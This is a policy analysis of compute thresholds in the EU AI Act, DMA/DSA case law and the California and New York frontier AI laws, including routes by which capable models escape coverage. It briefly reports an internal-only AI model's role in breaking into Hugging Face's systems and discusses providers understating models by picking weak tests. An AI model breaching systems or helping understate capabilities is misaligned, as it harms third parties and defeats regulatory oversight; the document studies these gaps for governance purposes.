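The American rules give a more stable answer about whether a particular model is covered than about which developers will be covered across the industry. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) expects more models to cross 10^26 as computing improves, which could bring in developers the legislature did not have in mind. The California Department of Technology collected public comments for its first recommendations through May 2026. It must recommend aligning with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, so a federal statute could change California's threshold even if it left state laws in place.

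In the EU, Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year. By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

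France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Raising it would not make the test clearer, and it would change the kind of uncertainty some providers face. If the threshold rose to 10^26 operations, the developer of model A, at 6.6 × 10^25, would no longer have a definite set of duties and a right to contest them. It would instead have no extra duties and a small chance of designation. Most companies would gladly give up that certainty for a lighter burden.

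The same internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to postpone. Providers may therefore get a new numerical threshold before an official explanation of which capabilities count as high-impact.

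## How have a presumption and a fixed line worked in EU platform law?

The Commission has published no decision on an attempt to rebut the AI Act's 10^25 presumption, but it has judged similar arguments from online platforms since 2023. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a company above certain figures for size and users is a "gatekeeper", and lets the company argue that it isn't. The Digital Services Act (DSA) has a fixed line, so platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties even if they can show that they are harmless. Companies have sued the Commission under both laws, so there are court judgments as well as Commission decisions.

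### The presumption in the Digital Markets Act

The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", companies that stand between businesses and their customers, such as the owners of the largest app stores, search engines and social networks. Gatekeepers must follow rules meant to keep these markets open. For example, the owner of a designated browser must prompt users to choose a default from a list that includes rival browsers.

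Under Article 3(1), a gatekeeper must meet three requirements, none of which contains a number. Article 3(2) adds a numerical presumption for each, as the General Court explained in *Bytedance v Commission* (2024):

| Requirement | The Commission may presume it if |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | The company had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the service in at least three member states |
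| A service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users | The service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or in the near future | The service reached those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all the numerical thresholds must notify the Commission, and may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its service exceptionally does not meet the requirements. The AI Act uses nearly the same words.

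The Commission has 45 working days to decide. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may reject them and designate the company immediately. If they do, it may open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. It has also accepted some arguments without investigating. A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply, so a company has no obligations for a service still under investigation.

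Article 3(8) lets the Commission designate a company below the figures after a longer investigation, which it aims to finish in twelve months. The Commission considers factors such as network effects and how hard users find it to switch, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026).

### Rebuttals since 2023

Companies have contested the presumption for at least thirteen services, counting the rulings that the Commission announced in September 2023, February 2024, May 2024 and October 2024:

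| Service | Commission's answer | Time from notification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Accepted outright, 5 September 2023 | 9 weeks | Not important gateways |
| TikTok | Rejected, 5 September 2023 | 9 weeks | About half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and growing fast |
| Messenger | Rejected, 5 September 2023 | 9 weeks | Meta's arguments did not manifestly call the presumptions into question |
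| Facebook Marketplace | Rejected, 5 September 2023; court annulled the designation in June 2026 | 9 weeks | As for Messenger |
| iMessage | Accepted after investigation, 12 February 2024 | 7 months | Not an important gateway |
| Bing | Accepted after investigation, 12 February 2024 | 7 months | 3.6% of search activity, 25 times smaller than Google Search |
| Edge | Accepted after investigation, 12 February 2024 | 7 months | 5.8% of browser activity, ten times smaller than Chrome; relies on an engine Microsoft does not control |
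| Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after investigation, 12 February 2024 | 7 months | Not an important gateway |
| TikTok Ads, X Ads | Accepted outright, 13 May 2024 | 10 weeks | Not important gateways |
| X | Accepted after investigation, 16 October 2024 | 7½ months | Not an important gateway |

Ten of the thirteen arguments succeeded, a high rate for a procedure meant for exceptional cases. But companies chose which services to contest, and presumably picked those where they had a good case. The Commission designated none of the five services it investigated, so the decisive step in practice was persuading it to open an investigation.

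The services that rebutted the presumption all had more than 45 million users, so they were not small in absolute terms. The Commission conceded that Edge had many users but compared it with Chrome, which was ten times larger. TikTok's rebuttal failed because it was half the size of the leading platforms, which was too close to them.

Opera Norway, which makes a rival browser, challenged the Commission's decision not to designate Edge. Designation would have required Microsoft to show its users a list of alternatives, probably including Opera. Opera argued that Edge was important on personal computers, where it accounted for 20% to 30% of browsing time on Windows machines. The General Court held that the DMA's category is simply "web browsers", so Edge's share across all devices was the right measure. It upheld the Commission's decision in full, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's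 press release *Digital Markets Act* (2 September 2026).

Meta had more success with Marketplace, where users buy and sell goods. On 31 July 2023, four weeks after the notification deadline, it limited how many listings each user could publish, which removed the criterion that the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission still relied on data from the previous three years. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Digital Markets Act* (3 June 2026), the General Court ruled that the Commission had to consider the facts as they stood when it made its decision, and had not explained why the change made no difference.

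This victory came too late to matter much. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation* (2026) reports that the Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025 because too few businesses still used it.

The Commission has also used its power to designate services below the thresholds. It designated iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, in April 2024 after an investigation of almost eight months. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few end users. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in the same way.

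### ByteDance v Commission

The leading judgment on rebuttal concerns TikTok. Its owner, ByteDance, accepted that it exceeded the thresholds, with a market value of more than €75 billion and 125 million EU TikTok users in 2022. But it argued that its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, that most of its value came from China, that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, and that many TikTok users also used rival platforms. The Commission sent ByteDance its preliminary views on 26 July 2023, received the reply a week later and designated the company on 5 September.

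ByteDance argued before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, that raising doubts about the presumptions should be enough to force an investigation. The court disagreed, relying on the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5). It held that a company's case against a presumption needs a "high degree of plausibility", but that the Commission could not demand conclusive evidence.

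The court was more generous about the kind of evidence a company can use, which doesn't have to be numerical as long as it relates directly to one of the presumptions. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody could rebut the presumption of a durable position, because the only evidence the DMA's recitals mention for it is how many years a company has exceeded the thresholds. But the court excluded ByteDance's arguments that designation would burden a challenger with compliance costs and defeat the law's purpose, because they did not address any particular presumption.

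ByteDance also tried to introduce figures comparing TikTok with a wider group of platforms. The court refused to consider them because the company could have sent them to the Commission but had not. A company can raise new arguments in court only to answer a point it had no earlier chance to comment on.

The General Court found that the Commission had wrongly treated ByteDance's low EU turnover and its evidence about advertising as irrelevant, and had not let the company comment on a finding that it had an "ecosystem" of connected services. These mistakes did not change the result, because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient. The court dismissed the case on 17 July 2024, about ten months after the designation. It had refused in February to suspend the designation.

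ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case in May 2026. The company's lawyers argued that a law meant for entrenched giants was being applied to challengers, and the Commission replied that it has to act before platforms become untouchable (Courthouse News). On 15 October, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

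The opinion keeps the standard of a high degree of plausibility, which Biondi restated as a demand for "genuinely compelling" arguments without obvious weaknesses. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that he called the General Court's use of the word "exceptionally" unfortunate. Biondi also concluded that the Commission must open an investigation whenever a company meets the standard, although Article 3(5) provides only that it "may". Schrepel, who regards the DMA as competition law in disguise, objects that the opinion reverses the safeguards of ordinary competition cases, in which the authority carries the burden of proof and a company can bring new evidence to court. His description is accurate, but the EU's legislators chose to depart from those rules so that the Commission could act faster.

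### The fixed line in the Digital Services Act

The DSA's line of 45 million monthly users is about 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more. Once the Commission designates a platform or search engine above the line, the service must assess and reduce its systemic risks and pay for independent audits. The American compute triggers, by contrast, take effect without a designation. The Commission cannot exempt a service above the line because it argues that it poses little risk, or designate one below the line because it seems dangerous.

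The Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine in August 2026, together with the platforms Roblox and Reddit (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In October 2025, OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, far above the line, but the designation took about ten months.

Since companies cannot argue about risk, the first lawsuits disputed how users were counted and the threshold itself. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside goods from other sellers. Only the part with other sellers makes it a platform under the DSA. Zalando had about 83 million monthly users, but it estimated from other sellers' share of the value of its sales that only about 31 million counted. In September 2025, the General Court ruled that the Commission could count all 83 million, because Zalando could not show which users had seen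 only its own products.

The line was therefore fixed, but the count still depended on a presumption, and the company had to carry the burden of disproving it.

Amazon challenged the line directly, arguing that applying these duties to online marketplaces breached fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and equal treatment. In November 2025, the General Court accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's business but found the interference justified. It held that legislators have wide discretion in this area and had made no manifest error in assuming that services with more than 45 million users, including marketplaces, could pose systemic risks, since such services can expose a great many people to illegal products or content. Amazon's argument that marketplaces are less risky than social networks did not win it an exemption.

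Both companies said they would appeal. ByteDance's appeal has taken more than two years, so final rulings may not come until 2027 or later.

The Commission also lost a dispute over how to count users. The DSA lets it charge the largest platforms a supervision fee based on their user numbers. In September 2025, the General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set out its counting method in the fee decisions instead of in a delegated act, as required. The companies did not have to show that the method itself was wrong.

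A rebuttable presumption does not prevent disputes over how to count users either. Under the DMA, Meta argued that the Commission should count only Messenger users who did not also use Facebook. Apple argued that it had five separate app stores, only one of which was large enough to meet the threshold. The General Court rejected both arguments, treating Apple's stores as a single service because they all connect developers with users, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Digital services* (2026). The DMA lets a company contest both the number and its significance, while the DSA lets it contest only the number.

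### How far the record applies to AI

The DMA's record suggests that a provider can rebut the AI Act's presumption by showing that its model is far behind the leaders, even if its training compute is well above 10^25. Microsoft rebutted the DMA's presumption this way for Edge and Bing, despite their many users. The Commission could easily compare them with their rivals by counting web page views and searches, but no comparable measure exists for a model's general ability. If a model trailed the leaders on most tests but matched them on one, its provider would choose the first comparison and the Commission the second, just as Microsoft and Opera chose different measures for Edge. The legal category of "web browsers" settled that argument, but the AI Act does not specify which tests count. Rebuttals about AI models will therefore probably be harder to predict, and the Commission may rely more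 on how far the compute exceeds the threshold.

The standard of proof does not automatically carry over to the AI Act. The General Court relied on two words, and the AI Act contains only one of them, "exceptionally", which is the one Biondi criticised. If a provider used this to argue for a lower standard, the Commission could answer that both laws require the company to "demonstrate" an exception to a presumption meant to save time.

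The AI Act also lacks the DMA's investigation stage. Under the DMA, a company that meets the "manifestly" test gets an investigation, in which the Commission gathers evidence from competitors and customers. The AI guidelines appear to use the same test for the final decision. The lack of an investigation may matter little to providers, since every company that got one under the DMA won, but the sample is only five services, three of them Microsoft's. It may matter more to the Commission, because an investigation would let it test a provider's claims about its model before accepting them.

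Timing is a bigger difference between platforms and AI models. A seven-month wait is tolerable for a browser that a company will run for decades. An AI model that ties with the leaders at notification may be clearly behind them seven months later, and obsolete before a court rules on an appeal. Marketplace was already off the list when Meta won, and most court victories for AI providers would probably also come too late to matter to the model in question. A judgment would still show other providers what standard to meet.

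The Marketplace ruling might also help a provider whose model falls behind while it waits for the Commission's decision. The Commission compares AI models with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, but the General Court held that the legality of a decision depends on the facts when the Commission adopts it. The provider could argue that a decision based on a comparison from six months earlier is unlawful. But the Marketplace dispute was about whether the service still belonged to a regulated category, and the AI guidelines deliberately fix the date of comparison. No court has considered this argument.

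The rule on late evidence would hurt AI providers more than it hurt ByteDance. TikTok's figures existed when ByteDance notified, whereas an AI provider often has to notify before training, when it has no test results. If a court refused to consider evidence missing from the notification, it would exclude the best proof that a model is weak. The General Court justified its strict approach by citing the DMA's short deadlines and a procedural regulation that requires companies to submit their arguments in an annex to the notification. The AI Act has no comparable deadline or regulation for classification, so a provider would have good grounds to ask for more flexibility.

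Companies will probably contest the presumption less often under the AI Act than under the DMA, because doing so does not suspend their duties. A company that contests under the DMA has no duties under it until it loses, and losing means changing how it does business. The ten successes out of thirteen are therefore a poor guide to how many AI providers will try or succeed.

Outsiders also have less chance of challenging a wrongly accepted rebuttal. Opera could sue because designating Edge would have brought it customers. A rival AI developer gains no similar benefit when another company has to assess its own model's risks, and a civil-society group would find it harder still to show that the decision affects it directly and individually. If the Commission wrongly released a dangerous model from the systemic-risk class, there might be nobody who could challenge the decision in court.

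The DSA cases are more useful for deciding how to count compute. If a provider's records do not separate training from evaluations, the Commission could cite *Zalando* to justify counting all the compute, so providers near 10^25 FLOP have a reason to log the two separately. A provider could cite the ruling on fees to challenge the Commission's method for counting compute, since that method is set out in non-binding guidelines. But the guidelines let providers use any method that is accurate enough, so this argument would matter only if the Commission replaced a provider's own total with one calculated by its method.

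The DSA also requires platforms to publish their user numbers every six months, which gives the Commission a figure to dispute. California and New York don't require developers to publish training compute, so a dispute like Zalando's would be hard to start there.

*Amazon* suggests that a court would also accept a fixed compute line, although compute is less closely connected to harm than user numbers are. A service with 45 million users can directly expose all of them to illegal products, while a model trained with 10^26 operations poses a risk only if the training produced dangerous abilities and someone misuses them or the model fails. But the General Court asked only whether the legislators had made a manifest error, and a crude proxy can pass that test. The judgment has no force in American courts, which also usually defer to legislators on economic regulation but might look harder at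 duties to publish information, since these can raise free-speech objections.

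## How can a capable model fall outside each trigger?

Some developers stay below a compute threshold to avoid the duties, while others have found a cheaper way to build the model they wanted. Both use largely the same techniques, and neither the AI Act nor the state laws make coverage depend on motive. By contrast, Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act forbids companies to split up their services in order to stay under the gatekeeper thresholds. The AI Act has no such rule for training compute, so to reach a model deliberately kept below the threshold, the Commission would have to designate it or accuse the provider of abuse of law, which is prohibited by a general EU principle best known from tax cases.

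Motive still matters to anyone drafting a remedy, because a ban on deliberately avoiding a trigger would not cover a company that trains efficiently for other reasons, and that company's model could be just as dangerous.

### Evidence of deliberate avoidance

There appears to be no public evidence that any developer has kept a model's training compute just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations to stay outside a law. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) is an early catalogue of ways to stay below a threshold. It argues that developers have an incentive to use these methods and estimates how much compute each could save, but documents no case of a developer using them for legal reasons.

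The available evidence suggests that developers train on other models' outputs to save money and make up for scarce chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents about training on American models' outputs. The stated aim is to offset US limits on chip sales. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post written at the AI company Zyphra, gives a simpler reason, that models produce training data far more cheaply than human experts do.

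A capable model can fall below a threshold without any legal planning, as the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10^24 operations, and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1, which R1 nearly matched on some tests. DeepSeek had much less compute than its American rivals, and it released R1 in January 2025, seven months before the EU's duties began.

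The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, though, because a developer that deliberately stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would look the same as one that ran out of money. Economists detect tax avoidance by looking for an unusual number of people just below a tax bracket. Doing the same for training compute would require accurate figures, and outsiders often have to guess at them.

The incentive to keep a training run below the threshold is probably strongest for a small company near the EU's limit. At 2024 prices, computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so duties costing €4 million a year would exceed that within two years. In California, a company with less than $500 million in revenue mostly owes a transparency report and incident reports, so it would gain little by holding a $70 million run just below 10^26.

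### Distillation

Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories routinely distill their own models, training smaller, cheaper versions for customers on the stronger models' outputs.

Estimates of how much compute distillation saves have become more cautious. Pistillo and Villalobos thought a distilled model might need up to ten times less compute than its teacher. Epoch AI guesses that a developer can get very close to the frontier across a broad range of skills with several times less compute, but doubts the saving reaches ten times. It expects much bigger savings for narrow skills.

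Size also affects how well a distilled model performs. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 55.5% and 49.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9% and 33.8%. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the reasoning of three commercial models. Its score on easy mathematics problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On harder problems it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% from training on questions and answers alone.

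If these estimates are right, distillation undermines the American threshold more than the EU's. If distillation cuts compute by a factor of four, a model that matches a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations takes 5 × 10^25, which is half the American threshold but five times the EU's. Even a tenfold reduction leaves it at 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold. Model B, the distilled model that stays below both thresholds, used about 22 times less compute than its teacher. It is probably well behind the teacher overall, though it might match the teacher in a few skills.

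The EU also counts the compute used to generate private training data, but this adds little to the total. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites an estimate that 16 million such exchanges contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. At that rate, the 28.8 million exchanges would contain at most 720 billion tokens. If Claude used a trillion parameters per token (an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't publish the number), generating them would have taken about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, a seventh of the EU's threshold.

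Distilled data may matter less than these volumes suggest. According to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The EU and both states count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a developer that relies on it moves closer to their thresholds.

Nobody has measured the effect of distillation on a leading model. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A White House memorandum of April 2026 claimed that models distilled without permission do not match the original's full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) disputes this, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model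 GLM 5.1. On Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and China's Kimi K3 scores 158, but SCSP cautions that such scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of good engineering.

### Building on another company's model

A company that starts from published weights immediately gets all of the original model's ability. The practice is now common. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, reports that the Chinese Qwen family accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. The open models available to start from are also improving. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that the time open models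 take to match the first closed model of their era has halved with each generation.

The EU's one-third threshold, above which a company that adapts a model becomes a provider, may be too high. Pistillo and Villalobos calculated that further training produces a statistically detectable improvement once it reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and mentioned a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with 1% or less. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company also counts as the provider if it brings a model to the EU inside its own product when the original developer has clearly excluded that market.

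The state laws rely more heavily on the original developer, because they have no separate test for modifications. If the original developer is abroad and ignores the law, the state may have nobody to hold responsible. Cooley notes that the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating in New York, and that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state.

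### More computation per answer

A developer can also make up for less training compute by using more compute each time the model runs. The model might reason for longer, or produce hundreds of answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is normally efficient can compensate for about 100 times less training compute, within limits. On this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could solve some problems as well as one trained with 10^26. Ansari uses the same two numbers only as an illustration.

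The extra cost per answer makes this impractical for a chatbot with millions of users. But someone looking for a single flaw in a bank's software might pay for 1,000 attempts, so some of the most dangerous uses could justify the expense.

None of the triggers counts inference compute, except that the EU counts compute used to generate training data. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the EU's code of practice requires the provider of a model already in the systemic-risk class to update its report if more inference compute or new tools materially change what the model can do. But the same change doesn't bring a model into the class without a designation. The company that adds the tools often isn't the developer, and it can't become a provider under the one-third test if it does no training.

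### Narrow models with dangerous skills

A biological model trained on DNA or protein sequences could help someone design a harmful agent, yet most such models use far less compute than chatbots. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train. That was ten times the threshold for biological models in Executive Order 14110, the only one of the four instruments that had a separate threshold for them.

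SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only foundation models, so a model that handles only DNA falls outside them even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's designation criteria mention biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The criteria can therefore help capture a chatbot that also handles protein sequences, but probably not a specialised protein model.

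A general-purpose model with one outstanding dangerous skill is harder to classify. If a small model matched the most advanced models at hacking but trailed them at everything else, the Commission would have to argue that its hacking skill gives it equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission could point to autonomy and access to tools, which are among the criteria, but the provider could reply that its model is far from the most advanced overall. The California and New York laws would not cover the model unless training it took more than 10^26 operations.

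### Splitting work or revenue

Developers cannot avoid the state laws' $500 million revenue test by splitting into smaller companies, because the test includes affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls or that have the same owner. But investment is not revenue, so a laboratory funded by investors rather than sales can avoid the heavier duties without splitting up.

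Neither state has a rule that combines affiliates' compute. If one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds another 6 × 10^25, the model is above the 10^26 threshold but neither company is. A court might disregard a split made only to stay below the threshold, but the statutes do not clearly require it to. The split makes no difference in the EU, where all the compute counts towards the model's total and the company that has the model developed and sells it under its own name is the provider.

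Spreading one training run across several cloud companies has no legal effect anywhere, but it makes the run harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the cloud company cooperates, and that accuracy falls when the developer divides the run among providers.

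### Keeping a model for internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Andrš, OpenAI's report found that an internal-only research model had the "broadest confirmed role" in the breach. Internal-only models can be riskier than released ones. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often remove safeguards for their own staff and may let a model edit company code or start training runs.

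*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says that whether the AI Act covers these models "remains an open question". The argument for coverage is that Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use. Kwon and Casper think most models doing real work inside a company would qualify, because they need tools and connections that turn them into a system.

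The argument against coverage starts from the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. 虎嗅网 regards this as a structural gap in the law. A laboratory could describe almost any internal use as research, though Kwon and Casper reply that the Act's research exemption is not meant for speeding up commercial development. Even if the Act applies, the Commission would receive less information, because the code of practice requires a detailed report on a particular model only when the provider places it on the market.

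The American triggers are stronger here because they do not depend on release. The state laws require large frontier developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, but not the underlying test results. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, though neither law defines that word. They do not have to publish a transparency report until they make the model available to others.

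A developer can also combine internal use with distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a smaller model trained on its outputs. In the EU, both models might escape the systemic-risk duties if internal use is exempt, unless the Commission treats them as versions of one model. In California, the company would be a frontier developer because of the teacher model, but the smaller model would need no transparency report.

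### What New York lost with its distillation clause

The clause in the original RAISE Act would mainly have covered smaller versions of leading companies' own models, which can be nearly as good as the larger ones. Epoch AI reports that in head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Under the amended Act, a company can release such a model without a transparency report if training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations.

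The case for dropping the clause is still fairly good. It covered only supervised learning, so a developer could have switched to using a stronger model to clean the training data or to grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning, both of which CNAS describes. Outside developers would also have struggled to apply the clause, because they usually don't know how much compute a closed teacher used. The clause would also have covered many harmless products. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls most distillation "rather benign", and a weaker copy of a model that its developer has already assessed may add little risk.

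These objections are strongest for outside developers, but the Act's $100 million spending test would have exempted most of them anyway. The objections are weaker for a company that distills its own model, because it knows the teacher's compute and has already studied the teacher's risks. New York could have kept the clause only for those companies, though its law would then have differed from California's.

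### What designation can and cannot catch

| Route | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Distilling another company's model | Teacher's compute excluded; designation possible | Not covered if the student's compute is below 10^26 |
| Adapting another company's model | New provider above a third of the original compute; designation possible | No duties unless the adapter itself uses more than 10^26 |
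| More computation per answer | Not counted; designation possible | Not counted |
| Specialised biological model | Not covered, and the Commission cannot designate it | Not covered |
| Splitting compute between companies | All of it counts | Unclear |
| Splitting revenue between companies | No effect on classification | Affiliates' revenue counts |
| Internal use only | Disputed | Covered above 10^26, with fewer duties |

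Designation is the EU's main way to cover models that fall outside the triggers by the first three routes, and the states have no equivalent. It does not depend on how much compute the provider used or why, so it works whether the provider avoided the threshold deliberately or stayed below it through efficient engineering.

The Commission first has to learn that the model exists, through its own inquiries or an alert from the scientific panel. The panel's members can test an openly published model themselves, so a strong distilled model with public weights is the easiest to identify. Testing may still miss a model that is dangerous only when someone uses 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer.

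Internal models are the hardest case because no outsider can try them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information about a model to show that the law applies, but can demand it only from companies it already knows are covered. The Commission can send requests to providers that have other models on the market, but it still has to know what to ask. Incidents may reveal some internal models. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but that developers may not have to report future ones.

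### Could a provider understate its model?

The right to rebut the presumption gives providers a way out that the American laws lack. Without inventing any results, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could choose tests on which the model does badly, or run them without the tools and long reasoning that bring out its full ability. The Commission could ask for an outside audit, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit and finds that only the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. It also judges that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

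Rebuttal is a poor choice for a dishonest provider, because it would have to tell the regulator about the model and keep meeting the extra duties until the rebuttal succeeded. Its advertising might contradict its evidence, and the Commission can test the model, fine the provider for misleading information and reverse its decision. Understating the compute and never notifying the Commission would attract much less attention, and a provider could do that under a fixed threshold too.

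An honest underestimate is more likely. A provider might test its model in good faith and rebut the presumption, and another company might then build the model into an agent that performs far better. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, but it may not know what the other company has built.

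## What happens to each trigger as training grows cheaper and larger?

A compute threshold goes out of date even if every developer is honest. Developers keep getting the same ability from fewer operations, so a model whose ability once took 10^26 operations to train can now fall well below the threshold. They also spend more on training every year, so models far from the frontier end up above it. The first trend is a reason to lower the threshold and the second is a reason to raise it, and both were under way before any of the four instruments took effect.

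### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A capability that takes *C* operations now will take *C* / *r*^*t* after *t* years. The requirement has fallen tenfold when *r*^*t* = 10, which gives

*t* = ln 10 / ln *r*

At *r* = 3, this is 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. A developer could then use 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26. That is a tenth of the American threshold and does not exceed the EU's.

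Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about twice the EU's threshold. At *r* = 3, a developer could have matched it with 10^25 operations about eight months after its release in March 2023, well before the AI Act became law. By December 2026, matching GPT-4 would take about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

A common estimate of *r* is 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources, which estimate that the compute requirement halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months (*r* = 2.8, 4 and 3). But published estimates range from 1.1 to 300, according to Anson Ho's literature review for Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. His guess is higher than most partly because he tries to include improvements in post-training, the reinforcement learning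 and other training done after the main run.

One of the higher estimates of algorithmic progress comes from MIRI, a research institute that focuses on the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each capability level. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates only 2.1× per year.

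| Estimate | *r* (yearly fall in compute needed) | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 3.1 years |
| Worked example | 3 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | 10 | 1 year |
| MIRI | 60 | 7 months |

The estimates vary this much because the data are poor. Developers often don't disclose training compute, and models reach the top of each benchmark too quickly for it to stay useful for long. Ho points out that one of his earlier papers assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and that correcting this might lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

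Gundlach and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by replacing the improvements in a small modern language model with older methods, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM to the Transformer design used in current language models, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a reduction of less than a factor of 100. An earlier study had estimated a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

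They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a modest Transformer and 29 times as much to match a better one. If this trend extends to 2023 training budgets, it accounts for most of a total 3,360-fold saving in compute, or 2.1-fold a year. On this view, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas comes from using more compute on a few old ones.

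If they are right, a fixed threshold goes out of date more slowly than the formula implies. Much of the measured gain goes only to developers who scale up, so those who stay below 10^25 miss it. Measured against other Transformers instead of LSTMs, the newer design they examined saves a constant factor of two, with no yearly growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also says that progress has favoured large-scale training, and it considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has the compute to use it. In that case, nobody could match a large model with a small run, and *r* would not matter for a threshold.

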